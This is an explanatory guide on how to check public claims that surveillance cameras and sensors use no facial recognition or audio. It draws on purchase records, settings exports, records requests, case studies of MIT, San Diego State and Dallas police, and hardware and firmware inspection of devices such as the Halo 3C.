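# How to verify claims that a surveillance system does not use facial recognition or audio

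## What a claim of no facial recognition or no audio covers

Depending on its software, a modern security camera may pick out faces, estimate ages, read number plates or listen. The recorders and servers connected to it can do much of the same work on the footage afterwards. People can't tell which of these functions are in use by looking at the camera, so universities, cities and shops publish statements about what their equipment does not do, usually on a page of frequently asked questions. Two common claims are that a system does not use facial recognition and does not use audio. Verifying such a claim means finding evidence for or against it that does not depend on the word of whoever made it. The first step is to examine the wording, which is often vaguer than it looks.

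*Campus Security Cameras*, a page the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote or revised after a faculty meeting on October 21, 2026, makes a typical claim: "the cameras have no facial recognition capabilities; and they do not record audio". The first half could mean that the cameras cannot detect faces at all, or that they detect faces and perhaps estimate age but never match one face with another. It could also mean that the cameras do no matching but a server might, that a server can match faces but nobody has turned the function on, or that MIT does no matching but a police force with a copy of the footage might. The second half could mean that there is no microphone, that there is one but it is off, or that it is on and software analyses the sound and then discards it. A person checking the claim would have to look in different places depending on which meaning was intended.

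### From finding a face to naming a person

Face detection determines whether an image contains a face and where it is, usually marking it with a box. A phone does this to focus, and a shop might do it to count people. Detection does not identify whose face it is.

Facial analysis goes beyond face detection and estimates traits from the face, such as age, gender or mood. According to *Amid security concerns, MIT to spend over $3 million* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, the technical specifications for the university's new cameras list real-time face detection and the sorting of people by age, gender and clothing colour at up to 35 feet. A system can have these functions without contradicting a claim of no facial recognition, if facial recognition means matching.

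Definitions of facial recognition differ, and some cover more than matching faces. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, found no universally accepted definition. In a 2021 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, described detection and analysis as related to recognition but distinct from it, yet defined "facial recognition technology" to include all three. One bill before Congress would cover systems that log features of the face, head or body to infer emotion or location, while another would cover only systems that identify people and verify who they are, so a camera that estimates shoppers' moods would fall under only the first. Some suppliers also sell analysis tools under the name of facial recognition.

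Engineers mostly use "facial recognition" to mean matching faces. NIST, the US standards agency, separates face recognition, which aims to identify a person, from face analysis, which characterises an image, and has tested them in separate programmes since 2023. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the US National Academies, explains that analysis works on one image, whereas recognition compares two. In this narrower sense, facial recognition covers only face verification and face identification. A buyer may still get both analysis and recognition in one package. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial face services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, each of which offered functions for detecting faces and smiles, classifying gender and age, and naming celebrities. Customers chose which of these to run by calling the relevant function.

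### How the same numbers count visitors or name them

Public statements almost never mention the step between detecting a face and matching it, in which software converts the face into a face embedding (also called a template). An embedding is a list of numbers computed so that images of the same person give similar lists. Matching programs compare these lists rather than the pictures themselves.

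*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes the method clearly. A neural network was trained at Google on triplets of images, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training pushed the network to place the two matching images closer together than the mismatched ones, by a fixed margin. The trained network represents each face as 128 numbers, which define a point on a sphere of radius 1 in 128 dimensions. The farther apart two points are, the less similar the faces.

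In a simplified example with two numbers per face, three photographs give the points A = (0.6, 0.8), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (1, 0), all on a circle of radius 1.

- From A to B the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = √0.08, or about 0.28.
- From A to C it is √(0.4² + 0.8²) = √0.80, or about 0.89.
- From B to C it is √(0.2² + 0.6²) = √0.40, or about 0.63.

If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, A and B match as one person and C counts as another. At 0.7, B and C also match, but A and C still don't, so the program needs another rule to decide whether there is one person or two. A "match" therefore depends partly on a setting that somebody chose. The scores that commercial products display aren't absolute either. The National Academies point out that each developer uses its own scale and that nobody should read a score as a probability.

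Suppose A, B and C are the three faces a shop's camera picked up in one morning, and the manager wants to know how many different people came in. The program compares each new point with the earlier ones, finds A and B closer than 0.5, and reports two visitors without using any names. But suppose the shop also keeps a photograph of a former employee, labelled with a name, and the program turns it into the point (0.71, 0.71). This lies 0.14 from A, 0.14 from B and 0.77 from C, so the same subtraction and threshold now give a name and two arrival times. The manager has added a labelled point to the list without changing the cameras, the software or that morning's numbers.

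Face verification compares one face with one other, such as a passport photograph, to check whether they match. Face identification compares one face with many stored faces to find which, if any, it matches. It needs a gallery, meaning a stored set of embeddings with names or other details attached. The difference matters to the public, and some companies have blurred it. ID.me said that it used only one-to-one matching but turned out to use one-to-many as well, according to EPIC's *Senators Urge FTC to Investigate ID.me’s Facial Recognition Claims* (2022). The visitor count fits neither definition neatly, because it compares one face with many stored faces but never finds out who anybody is. The National Academies count it as facial recognition, since they list "Has this person been seen before?" among the questions the technology answers. A shopkeeper who thinks recognition means putting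 a name to a face would sincerely deny using it.

Timothy Banks, a lawyer, doubts that a bare list of numbers is always personal information. In *The Privacy Officer's Guide to Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (Banks, 2024), he objects that Canada's privacy commissioners never explained how anyone could be re-identified from the numerical representations that a chain of shopping centres derived from faces at its mall directories. His objection has some merit, because the numbers identify nobody until someone has a labelled photograph and the program that produced the numbers. But both are easier to get than they used to be, and an attacker may not even need the photograph.

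Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, trained a small network to convert embeddings from one recognition model into input for an image generator, then tested the generated faces on four other recognition systems. On average, these systems accepted 84 per cent of the faces as the right person when the embeddings came from one ordinary model, and 77 per cent when they came from another. For four models designed to protect privacy, the averages were 68 to 84 per cent. Without the conversion network, they were between 5 and 8 per cent. The test conditions favoured the attacker: the photographs were good portraits of celebrities, the threshold accepted one wrong pair in a hundred, and the attacker could run their own images through the model that had made the embeddings. Even so, a promise that a system stores "only numbers"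 or "no images" is much weaker than it sounds.

### Appearance search

Appearance search can also follow a person without using the face, by matching clothing, build or other visible traits across footage. Veritone, a US software company, sells a tool called Track that does this. An *MIT Technology Review* article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a demonstration in which a user could search for people by body size, gender, hair, shoes, clothing and accessories. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, noted that the tool escapes most facial recognition laws because it uses no biometric data. A police force that uses Track can truthfully say it does not use facial recognition and still trace one person from camera to camera.

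Some products include what looks very much like face matching under another name. Motorola Solutions' sales flyer *Avigilon Appearance Search Technology* (2021) describes a search by clothing colour, gender and age category, or from an uploaded photograph. According to the flyer, the search also uses the unique characteristics of a person's face, so it can still find the same person after a change of clothes. Someone checking a customer's claim not to use facial recognition would want to know whether "appearance search" is on, as well as anything labelled "facial recognition".

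### What "no audio" leaves open

The usual claim, that a device does not record audio, covers only the last of several stages in handling sound. The device may still contain a microphone, which produces a signal whenever it has power. Speech software commonly samples that signal 16,000 times a second.

The simplest use of the samples is to measure loudness. A meter that reports one average level per second reduces 16,000 samples to one number, and nobody can recover words from it. A meter that reported thousands of levels per second would come close to recording the sound itself, so a claim that a sensor "only measures noise levels" means little without the reporting interval.

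Acoustic event detection software classifies sounds such as gunshots, breaking glass and shouting. It analyzes short stretches of sound, typically held in memory briefly and then overwritten, and outputs a label and a time. Keyword spotting applies the same technique to a fixed set of words. A device that reacts to "help" has to process all speech near it to detect that word, even if it keeps none of the rest.

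Transcription turns all of the speech into text. The usual claim that a device records no audio is most misleading here, because the device could transcribe a whole conversation and delete the sound, and its owner could still make the claim. The text is also tiny, at roughly 900 characters for a minute of speech at 150 words, compared with nearly two million bytes for the uncompressed sound.

The last two functions are storing the sound and sending it somewhere else. They are separate because a guard can listen live to a microphone that nobody is recording. UW-Green Bay, a campus of the University of Wisconsin, prohibits both audio recording and live listening, "except in an emergency or as allowed by law". The University of Illinois' *Security Cameras* policy prohibits audio recordings outright but does not restrict live listening, sound classification or cameras that contain microphones.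 Stanford's rule against audio recording also covers devices that residents might bring. Its *Video Safety and Security Systems* cites the rule as one reason for keeping video doorbells off university residences.

### Capability, configuration and use

A claim that a system has no facial recognition or no audio may be about its capability (what it can do), its configuration (which functions are on), or its use (what people do with it). A system that lacks a capability cannot have it turned on, and nobody can use a function that is off. But a function that nobody uses may still be on, and turning on one that is off may take only an administrator's password or an update to the device's firmware (its built-in software).

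The Dallas police's denial covered only the use of facial recognition. Wood (2026), in *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*, reported that the cameras have facial recognition capabilities and that the police do not plan to use them. MIT's and the University of Michigan's denials about audio concern how the cameras are configured. MIT's spokesperson told The Tech that the cameras' audio recording features were off, as the law requires. The University of Michigan's *Security Camera Data* states that the university has disabled all audio features of "permanently installed" cameras. This wording implies that those cameras have audio features, and it does not cover temporary cameras.

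A single sentence on MIT's page of October 2026 contains claims at two levels. The statement that the camera program "does not use AI" is about use, while the statement that the cameras "have no facial recognition capabilities" is about capability, which is the strongest kind of claim. A specification sheet showing a face-matching function would refute the second statement but not the first.

A claim also covers a particular component. A camera without face software can send video to a server that has it. The flyer from Motorola Solutions advertises an appliance that adds appearance search to existing cameras from other makers, provided that they follow ONVIF, a common industry standard for connecting security equipment. The manual of such a camera would support the statement that "the cameras" have no appearance search, but it would not show whether the system does.

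A claim of no facial recognition may apply only to the present. North Carolina State University "does not currently use" it, an official told Technician, its student newspaper. Campus police at Loyola University New Orleans, whose supplier sells facial recognition products, had "no plans" to use any, according to The Maroon, its student newspaper. These phrases aren't evasive in themselves, but they don't commit either university to anything next year. MIT consulted an advisory group in the summer of 2026 on whether to use AI with its cameras, decided against it, and now has "no plans to revisit the issue". If it had decided to use AI, its May denial would have been accurate when made but out of date by winter. Legal bans can change too. Fortune (2025) listed Virginia and New Orleans among the places that had already reversed bans on police facial recognition.

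### Footage that somebody else searches later

Who makes the claim matters as much as its tense, because the claim may not cover others who obtain the footage. Stanford states that the university does not use facial recognition tools, but warns that a government agency that obtains the footage by subpoena or search warrant may do so. Few institutions are as frank. Any recording that shows a face clearly enough can be run through a matching program, whatever the camera itself can do. Consumer Reports quoted the privacy scholar Chris Gilliard making this point about home cameras. Fortune reports that some police officers under local bans have asked other forces to run facial recognition searches for them.

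Ordinary surveillance footage is poorly suited to a later facial recognition search. Almost all security cameras film a scene without detecting faces, which the National Academies note usually lowers image quality and therefore the accuracy of any match. Their test case is the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, when facial recognition failed to identify the two perpetrators although government databases held their photographs. For the study, researchers added a photograph of the convicted bomber to a gallery of 12 million police portraits and searched it with two images from the original footage. All the algorithms that NIST tested found him from one image, despite blur and a partly hidden chin, and ten ranked him first. None found him from the other image, which was blurred and shot from above.

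The first result means that a denial can become less meaningful over time, because footage that no program could match when it was recorded may be searchable ten years later if anyone still has it. The retention period is therefore part of the claim, although it usually appears under another heading on the same web page. Michigan deletes footage after 30 days unless it bears on an incident or investigation. Stanford keeps it for at least 32 days, and holds recordings for a criminal investigation until somebody asks for their deletion. A short retention period that is consistently followed prevents most later searches, but not searches of clips already shared outside the organization.

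### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

No single document can show that a system does not recognise faces, although one screenshot of a face-matching menu in operation, or one invoice for the licence, can show that it does. The National Academies list stealth among the characteristics of facial recognition, since an observer can hardly tell whether it is running in a given place, or for what purpose. The face search may also take place on a computer that is not connected to the camera.

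Checking the cameras themselves is the easy part of verification, but it still takes more work than one would guess. If five of a campus's 500 cameras have face matching turned on, an inspector who checks the settings of 50 cameras chosen at random will miss all five about 59 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the inspector has to check 225. These figures assume that face matching stays on. If an operator enables it only during protests, an inspection at another time could cover all 500 cameras and find nothing.

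A clean inspection is evidence that the function is absent, and its strength depends on how likely the inspection was to find the function if it were there. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that five cameras have the function and a 90 per cent chance that none do. After 50 cameras are inspected and found clean, the 10 per cent should drop to about 6 per cent, and after 225 to roughly half of one per cent. A test that would have come out clean either way, such as asking the supplier's sales office, should hardly change it.

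How hard a claim is to verify depends on its scope. A technician can check that a given sensor model contains no microphone by opening a few units, because a missing part cannot be switched on remotely. Checking that the cameras on a campus have face matching off today is harder, but a person with access to all the settings could do it. Inspecting the equipment cannot show that nobody has ever run the footage through a matching program, and the people making the claim may not know either. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts told The Markup (2021), a technology news site, that police under a local ban can find it difficult to track where their tips come from and to be sure that facial recognition played no part in them.

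## Checking a public statement against purchase records and manuals

Anyone checking a statement about a camera can start with the product documents and purchase records for that equipment. The product documents list the functions the device has, and the purchase records list what the customer paid for. Neither shows whether a function is on today. To find that out, the checker needs an export of the running system's settings and a log of who changed them.

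### From the statement to the model number

Verification starts with copying the statement word for word, along with its date, the page's address and the name of whoever made it, because web pages change without notice. *Is SDSU watching?* (2026), republished by Times of San Diego, is an investigation by The Daily Aztec, the student newspaper of San Diego State University (SDSU). The article first stated that campus police had spent over $1.3 million on cameras, but a later copy attributes the spending to SDSU and adds that the money came from a maintenance reserve. That edit was harmless, but a university could just as quietly change "the cameras have no facial recognition" to "we do not use facial recognition", and only someone with a dated copy could prove it. A copy in a public archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, is better than a screenshot because anyone can look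 up when the archive made it.

The next step is to find the exact camera model, because the maker's name alone is weak evidence of what a camera can do. SDSU and Loyola University New Orleans both bought cameras from Avigilon, a Motorola Solutions brand. Avigilon advertises facial recognition, and SDSU's police describe it as a feature they have chosen not to use. Loyola's police chief told The Maroon that the university's cameras have "pattern recognition" but not facial recognition. Both accounts could be true if the universities bought different models or licences.

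Model numbers appear on quotes, purchase orders, inventories and a label on the camera, which is usually out of reach. The checker also needs the name and version of any software that receives the video, since the analysis may happen there. *Camera Expansion and Omnilert AI Deployment Report*, a board paper from the school district UCISD, lists 726 cameras and 33 separate servers for gun-detection software. Someone who read only the camera manuals would probably never learn that the district scans its video for guns.

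### Reading the data sheet and the manual

A data sheet is the maker's summary of one model, usually a few pages of specifications. The manual is longer and more useful because it explains where each function is in the menus, whether it is on by default, and whether any operator or only an administrator can change it. In *DPS responds to student concerns over newly-placed security cameras*, Park (2026) reported that Quchee Collins, the head of public safety at the University of Rochester, gave an assurance that the cameras there black out residential windows at the hardware level. In many cameras, such a mask is a menu setting that an administrator can delete. The manual would show whether Rochester's cameras work that way.

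The checker then lists every analytic function in the maker's own words and works out what each one does, because makers use different names for the same function and a name that sounds alarming may describe something mild.

| Wording in a product document | What it usually means | Denial it would contradict |
|---|---|---|
| "Face" in a list of object types | Face detection | "The cameras cannot detect faces" |
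| Age, gender, mask or glasses as "attributes" | Facial analysis | "The cameras cannot analyse people" |
| Face watchlist, face match | Face identification | "No facial recognition capabilities" |
| Search by description or from a photo | Appearance search, sometimes with face matching | Depends on whether the search uses the face |
| Built-in microphone | The camera can pick up sound | "The cameras have no microphones" |
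| Audio detection, gunshot detection | Acoustic event detection | "The cameras cannot listen", but not "we do not record audio" |

An "audio input" is weaker evidence than a built-in microphone. It is a socket, and does nothing until somebody plugs a microphone into it.

### Licences, settings and the change log

Suppliers often sell advanced functions separately, with a licence for each camera or server. An invoice that lists face matching is strong evidence that the customer could use it and wanted it enough to pay. An invoice that does not list it is weaker evidence that the customer could not use it, because some suppliers include such functions in a general licence, offer free trials, or add functions for every customer in an update. The checker therefore also needs the supplier's description of what the licence included when the customer bought it.

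A configuration export is a file that lists the settings of a camera or server at one moment. It is the first document in the chain that gives direct evidence of whether a function is on. Somebody can change the setting an hour later, so the checker also asks for the change log, which records who changed which setting and when.

A log may not cover the whole period between two settings exports. Suppose that exports from 1 March and 1 September both show face matching off, and that the system keeps its log for 90 days. A log obtained on 1 September goes back only to 3 June, so it misses the first 94 days after the March export. Somebody could have turned face matching on in April and off again in May, and neither the exports nor the log would show it. Collecting the log every two months would close the gap.

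An export normally comes from the institution or its integrator (the company that installed and configured the system), and both have an interest in the answer. It is still better evidence than an FAQ, because falsifying an export takes more deliberate dishonesty than writing an optimistic FAQ.

### Getting the documents

Public bodies in the United States must release many of these records on request. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, and each state has its own law for state and local bodies, including public universities and police departments. The requester describes the records in writing to the body that holds them, usually without having to give a reason. The body can release them in full, black out parts, or refuse and cite an exemption. The requester can normally challenge the exemption.

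A narrow request tends to work better than one for "all records about AI cameras". For a check like this one it would name:

- the supplier's proposal and the signed contract
- purchase orders and invoices, including the licence lines
- the inventory of cameras and servers, with model numbers and firmware versions
- the current configuration export
- the change log for a stated period
- any written policy on who may use which function

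The first two items are the easiest to get because accounts departments keep them anyway. The export is harder because records laws generally cover documents an agency already holds and do not require it to create new ones. The agency may therefore refuse to produce a settings file that does not exist yet. If the manual mentions a standard settings report, the requester can ask for it by name.

Agencies commonly withhold camera locations, network details and anything the supplier has marked as a trade secret. Texas law, for example, makes the specifications and locations of many security systems confidential but makes spending on them public, so a requester there may get the invoice without the settings. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because network addresses would help an intruder, and the requester can offer to accept a copy of the settings without them. To test a claim about facial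 recognition, the requester only needs to see each model, the name of each function, and whether that function is on or off.

Secrecy about microphones is harder to explain. Park reports that Collins would not say whether Rochester's cameras can record audio, citing "proprietary and operational security reasons". Brown University states in its published policy that its cameras do not record audio, and MIT and the University of Michigan have made similar statements on their websites. A supplier's contract might restrict what Rochester can disclose, which would explain the word "proprietary". The security reason is less clear, because knowing that a camera cannot record audio would be of little use to a burglar.

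Institutions aren't always consistent about what is dangerous to reveal. SDSU's police told the student reporters that signs marking the cameras would endanger the public, according to Times of San Diego. But the reporters had already obtained a building-by-building list of the cameras through a records request.

State records laws generally do not cover private institutions such as MIT, Brown and Rochester, so people checking claims there rely on leaked documents, contractors' paperwork, or a committee whose members have a right to see the files.

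### MIT: cameras that can sort people by age

MIT is private, and the documents in its case became public through its student newspaper, The Tech. The paper reviewed quotes from contractors and a proposal from Siemens, the integrator, to install 521 cameras in academic buildings for nearly $2 million. Of these, 501 have one lens and 20 have four. Most of the new cameras are from the Wisenet AI line, made by the South Korean company Hanwha Vision. The specifications list face detection, sorting by age, gender and clothing colour, and detection of loitering, crowds and face masks.

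None of these functions matches one face with another, so the specifications do not refute MIT's claim that the cameras lack facial recognition capabilities. Press reports can give the opposite impression. The Tech wrote that the cameras support "recognizing faces, license plates, vehicles, and other objects". Lee (2026), in *The MIT Professors Bedazzling Security Cameras to Highlight Campus Surveillance*, summarised the same report as saying that the cameras can be activated to "identify faces". A reader could easily take "identify faces" to mean naming people, but a camera that "recognises" faces in the same way as it recognises vehicles is probably only distinguishing faces from other kinds of object.

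A comment on *MIT to Become Hotbed of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, supports the milder reading. The pseudonymous commenter, who claimed almost 40 years in physical security, listed the functions of Hanwha's newest AI cameras. The list includes faces as an object type, with age, gender, masks and glasses as attributes, but not face matching. The comment is only a lead, but a checker can look for the same functions in the data sheet. The commenter also doubted The Tech's report that nearly all the cameras can pan, tilt and zoom, and guessed that most were fixed domes. The disagreement may arise because data sheets for fixed cameras often give pan and tilt ranges too, meaning the angles at which an installer can set the lens by hand. Anyone with the model numbers could quickly check which type the cameras are.

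The commenter's list also includes audio detection, but MIT's denials about audio cover only recording. If a camera can also raise an alert at a loud noise, detection and recording may be separate settings, and turning off one may not turn off the other.

MIT also writes that its program does not use AI "to observe or analyze campus activity", and that the new cameras did not change how it uses cameras. Both claims are about use, so the specifications cannot refute them, but the wording of the first would still allow AI that monitors the cameras themselves. The Tech reported that MIT will continually monitor the new cameras with a program called Ai-RGUS, which seems to be for checking that cameras work.

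Much of MIT's statement remains unchecked. The Tech gives a product line but no model numbers, and does not identify the software that receives and stores the video. Its documents concern new cameras, whereas the statement covers the whole program, including older ones. Neither the article nor MIT's page includes a settings export. MIT's advisory group on AI could perhaps have examined such records, but Lee reports that MIT kept many eligible faculty members off it. Catherine D'Ignazio, one of the professors who decorated cameras in protest, said the administration knew what view they would take. A review would have been more convincing from a group that included known critics.

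### San Diego State: "not used" and "disabled"

SDSU is a public university, so its students could request records, and those records show much more than MIT's. In 2024 The Daily Aztec obtained a proposal from Avigilon that listed the university's "desired capabilities". The list began with "AI-based capabilities to detect anomalies such as unusual events or behaviors" and also included licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and AI searches of footage for people's physical characteristics.

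This list of desired capabilities is much better evidence of what the buyer wants than a data sheet. Nearly every recent camera from a large maker has some analytics, as the commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out, so buying one is weak evidence that the buyer wants them. The list still calls for some caution because it appeared in the seller's document, and sellers have reason to exaggerate what a customer wants.

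The university police describe a much smaller purpose. Their spokesperson, Amanda Stills, told The Daily Aztec that the main goal was to notice when a camera failed or something blocked its view, which the campus might previously have missed for some time. She said the police would not use "face watchlists", a function that alerts an operator when a chosen face appears on camera. In May 2026, again describing only how the cameras are used, she wrote that they "are not used for behavioral tracking, profiling or facial recognition", according to Times of San Diego.

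A few days later, University Herald's *Outrage Erupts in San Diego State University* (2026), citing Yahoo News, reported a stronger version, in which a police spokesperson said that facial recognition and advanced behaviour analytics are disabled. A settings export could confirm or refute "disabled", while checking "not used" would also require records of what operators did. But the stronger wording is second-hand, so it can't be treated as the university's exact position without the original statement.

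Anomaly detection, one of the functions that SDSU kept, may process sound. Stills told The Daily Aztec that the AI would be limited to "technical diagnostics" and "anomaly detection", including motion in restricted areas. According to Avigilon, its cameras detect anomalies by learning what is normal for a place, such as the usual routes, times and speeds of movement, and also the usual sound volume. The May denial does not mention audio, and neither does the list of functions that University Herald reported as disabled. Whether anomaly detection processes sound at SDSU depends on settings that neither article reports.

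The search function for physical characteristics raises a similar problem. If SDSU wanted Avigilon Appearance Search, which also uses the face, a denial of facial recognition would be accurate only if the search, or the face part of it, were turned off. The police told The Daily Aztec in 2024 that they would not access the search, but a checker would still want to find that function in the export.

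The records also have weaknesses. The 11 functions that the student reporters took from Avigilon's website, including facial recognition and audio detection, describe its AI cameras in general, not the specific models on campus. The police said that the list of locations was not the latest version. Times of San Diego reported that more than 330 cameras, or 28 per cent of the total, were in residence halls, but 330 is only about 25 per cent of 1,300. The list may have covered only about 1,200 cameras and omitted the rest.

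In the two investigations, the students cite a proposal, a contract and a list of locations, but no licence list, settings export or change log, which are the records needed to check whether facial recognition is off. SDSU is a public body, so someone could request these records.

### Dallas: a function the police say they have

The Dallas police admit in Wood's report that their new cameras have facial recognition, so a checker does not need a data sheet to establish that capability. The admission is fairly reliable, since a department facing local opposition to surveillance had little reason to invent the capability.

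The rest of their statement, that they do not plan to use it, is about intent, which purchase records cannot refute. Some records would make it less believable, such as a paid licence for face matching or an order to connect the cameras to a database of police photographs. The absence of both would fit the denial. Wood's report leaves open whether the function is on, who could turn it on, and whether a written rule forbids it. If no rule exists, a new chief could change the plan without breaking any promise.

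### Reasons for trusting a disabled setting

Institutions give several reasons for believing that an available function is off. The best is MIT's legal reason for turning off audio recording, which is that Massachusetts makes it a crime to record a conversation secretly. A university that broke that law would risk prosecution and lawsuits, and would gain very little from corridor recordings. This makes the claim more believable but doesn't confirm any particular camera's settings, because an installer can leave a microphone on by mistake.

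According to Times of San Diego, Stills said that SDSU had limited the functions out of concern for privacy, campus policies and community expectations, and that the police did not plan to invest in more AI technology. The university can change either decision. The police also told The Daily Aztec that they had written no new policy for the AI functions and were following one from 2020, along with a California State University system policy. A policy written before the upgrade may be too general to cover who can turn on a face watchlist.

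According to Park, Collins said at Rochester that everything on the software side sits behind secure firewalls. Firewalls keep outsiders out, but they don't stop an administrator who has permission from changing the settings, and a denial is a claim about what the institution's own staff do.

However, SDSU's home city, San Diego, fitted thousands of streetlights with sensors in 2016 to collect traffic and weather data, and the sensors turned out to contain cameras. The Daily Aztec reports that investigators used the footage at least 35 times during the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. The city had not announced this purpose, but people used the equipment for it once they had a strong reason. A dormant face watchlist could likewise be turned on after a serious crime on campus, and many people would then support doing so.

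### Where the paper trail runs out

A camera system's data sheet describes what the product can do, regardless of which functions a customer has turned on. Critics sometimes mistake it for proof of what an institution does.

Manuals and purchase records can also go out of date. SDSU's project replaced older cameras but only updated the software on newer ones, according to The Daily Aztec. If an update adds functions to a camera, the data sheet from the year of purchase will not list them, even though the housing and model number are the same. Updates can also remove functions. The checker should find out which firmware version a device is running, use the manual for that version, and read the maker's release notes for every version since the purchase.

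Inventories have a similar problem because they list only what somebody entered. Brown University's policy allows a vice president to authorise temporary concealed cameras for criminal investigations. An institution could reasonably leave such cameras off any list it releases, and a checker using that list would not know they existed. Even a complete set of Brown's invoices, manuals and logs would not reveal a face search that a government agency ran on footage obtained from Brown.

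## Examining the hardware and firmware

A checker who can get hold of the device does not have to rely on paper records alone. They can look for microphones on its circuit board and for face or speech software in its firmware. Finding either can disprove a claim that the device has none. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, and the result may not apply to other devices in the building.

### Photographs and parts lists

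An examiner can sometimes see inside a device without opening it. Companies need approval under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules to sell radio-transmitting devices in the United States, and their applications normally include photographs of the inside. The FCC publishes the photographs in a database that anyone can search by the approval number on the device's label. A clear photograph may show a microphone, a camera or the markings on the main processor.

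This record has gaps. A maker can ask the FCC to withhold the photographs for the first few months. If a product gets its Wi-Fi from a ready-made radio module, the maker can often rely on the module's own approval, so the photographs on file may show only the module. A device without a radio usually needs only the supplier's declaration that it meets the interference limits, so the supplier files no photographs.

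A full parts list would reveal more, because it names every component. Makers usually keep theirs confidential, although a large buyer may be able to get one before signing a contract. Some makers publish a shorter list of sensors. Google's public guide to the sensors in its smart home devices, for example, includes microphones and explains that they can detect particular sounds or nearby motion as well as record. An examiner can compare such a list with the components on the board.

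### The circuit board

Most small electronics use MEMS microphones, which are metal boxes a few millimetres long with a pinhole to let in sound. The hole may open through the circuit board to the other side, so the examiner has to look at both faces. The examiner then looks up the markings on any likely part and traces its connections to the processor. Makers often sell versions of a product with and without a microphone on the same board. Empty solder pads mean that this unit has no microphone there, but units from another batch might. A loudspeaker can also act as a crude microphone if its wires lead to an input, so an examiner who wants to rule out audio capture should check those connections too.

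A device with a microphone wired to its processor can pick up sound, and its memory limits how much it can store. At the usual sampling rate, uncompressed speech takes up 32,000 bytes a second. A cheap sensor with 256 kilobytes of memory and no other storage could hold about eight seconds of that, or about two minutes if it compressed the speech to 2,000 bytes a second. A device with 8 gigabytes free could hold about 46 days of compressed speech. A device with a network connection can send sound as fast as it arrives, so its memory doesn't limit how much it can transmit.

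### The firmware

Some manufacturers offer firmware for download on their websites. Otherwise, the examiner has to copy it from the device's memory chip, which takes skill, though the skill is not rare. Rapid7's *Flashrom to Hexedit to Root* (2025) describes an exercise in which a researcher from the security company led visitors to DEF CON, an annual hacking conference, step by step through extracting a smart camera's firmware and taking control of the camera.

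Unless the maker has encrypted it, the firmware usually unpacks into ordinary files: programs, libraries (packages of ready-made code), settings and trained models.

| Find | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A general image library that includes face functions | Very little, since developers use such libraries to resize pictures and for much else | Whether any program calls the face functions |
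| A face-detection model | The device has the means to find faces | Whether the model ever runs |
| A face-embedding model | The device has the means to compute embeddings for matching | Whether there is a gallery, and where |
| A keyword model | The device has the means to pick out set phrases | Which phrases are active |
| A transcription model | The device has the means to turn speech into text | Whether it keeps or sends the text |
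| Code that writes microphone samples to a file | The device can record | Whether anything triggers the code |
| A setting that reads "face matching: off" | The function probably exists and was off when the examiner copied the file | Its state on any other day |

A model's output is a better guide to what it does than its file name, since a developer can call a model anything. A face-detection model takes a picture and returns the coordinates of boxes, with a score for each. A facial-analysis model returns a few numbers, perhaps one for each age band. An embedding model returns a much longer list of numbers, such as FaceNet's 128. An examiner can test a suspected embedding model on a few hundred sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. If the two photographs of the same person nearly always produce the closest lists, the model can match faces. Among speech models,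 a keyword model gives a score for each set phrase and one for everything else, whereas a transcription model gives scores for letters or fragments of words and is usually a far larger file.

A device may contain a model it doesn't use. Developers often copy a whole software package into a product to get one function and leave the rest unused. To find out which parts run, the examiner can start the device, or a simulated copy of it, and watch which files its programs open. This shows only what happens under the test conditions.

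### The Halo 3C

The Halo 3C looks like a smoke detector and raises alerts for vaping, smoke, bad air, shouting and gunshots. Its maker, Motorola Solutions subsidiary IPVideo Corporation, sells it for places where cameras are unacceptable, such as school toilets. Campus Safety's launch report, *IPVideo Corporation Debuts Next-Gen HALO IoT Smart Sensor* (2022), called it ideal for private areas because it "does not use a camera or record audio". IPVideo Corporation's *Administrator Manual* (2024) made the stronger claim that the sensor was "designed to prohibit any direct monitoring or recording" of video or audio.

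Reynaldo Vasquez-Garcia was 16 when he noticed several of the sensors on his Portland-area high school's network, according to 404 Media's *It Looks Like a School Vape Detector*. A new one cost more than $1,200, so he waited until one turned up on eBay. He and a fellow hacker known as nyx took it apart, copied its firmware and presented their findings at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. Notebookcheck's *Next-gen school smoke detector sparks privacy concerns with embedded microphones* reports that they found microphones, air and motion sensors, and a Raspberry Pi Compute Module 4, a small general-purpose computer. The software on such a computer almost entirely determines what it does with a microphone.

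Avigilon's data sheet *HALO 3C Smart Sensor*, dated July 2023, two years before the talk, listed two MEMS microphones for "Audio Analysis Only". But a customer could easily have missed them. IPVideo Corporation's manual labels the microphones in its diagrams of two earlier Halo models but leaves them out of the parts list for the 3C. The product page on Avigilon's website, also titled *HALO 3C Smart Sensor*, advertises 12 built-in sensors and never uses the word "microphone". On the same page, Avigilon promises that an add-on occupancy sensor "operates without video or audio" but makes no such promise about the Halo itself, so whoever wrote the page may well have known that the two products differ in this respect.

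The manual describes fairly well what the Halo normally does with sound. The audio sensor is on by default and detects aggression, gunshots and spoken phrases. To test phrase detection, an administrator stands under the Halo and says the active phrase, such as "Help Emergency", slightly louder than usual. The Halo can send other building systems a noise level in decibels and yes-or-no flags for events such as a gunshot or a call for help. Its readable logs hold one set of readings per second, which is far too few to reconstruct words. The logs go back no more than three days and are lost when the Halo loses power, so an examiner should download them before unplugging it.

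An administrator can also turn the audio sensor off, which removes the sound-related functions and data from that unit. The manual does not explain whether this cuts off the microphones or only makes the software ignore them. An examiner could find out by inspecting the firmware or measuring the circuit.

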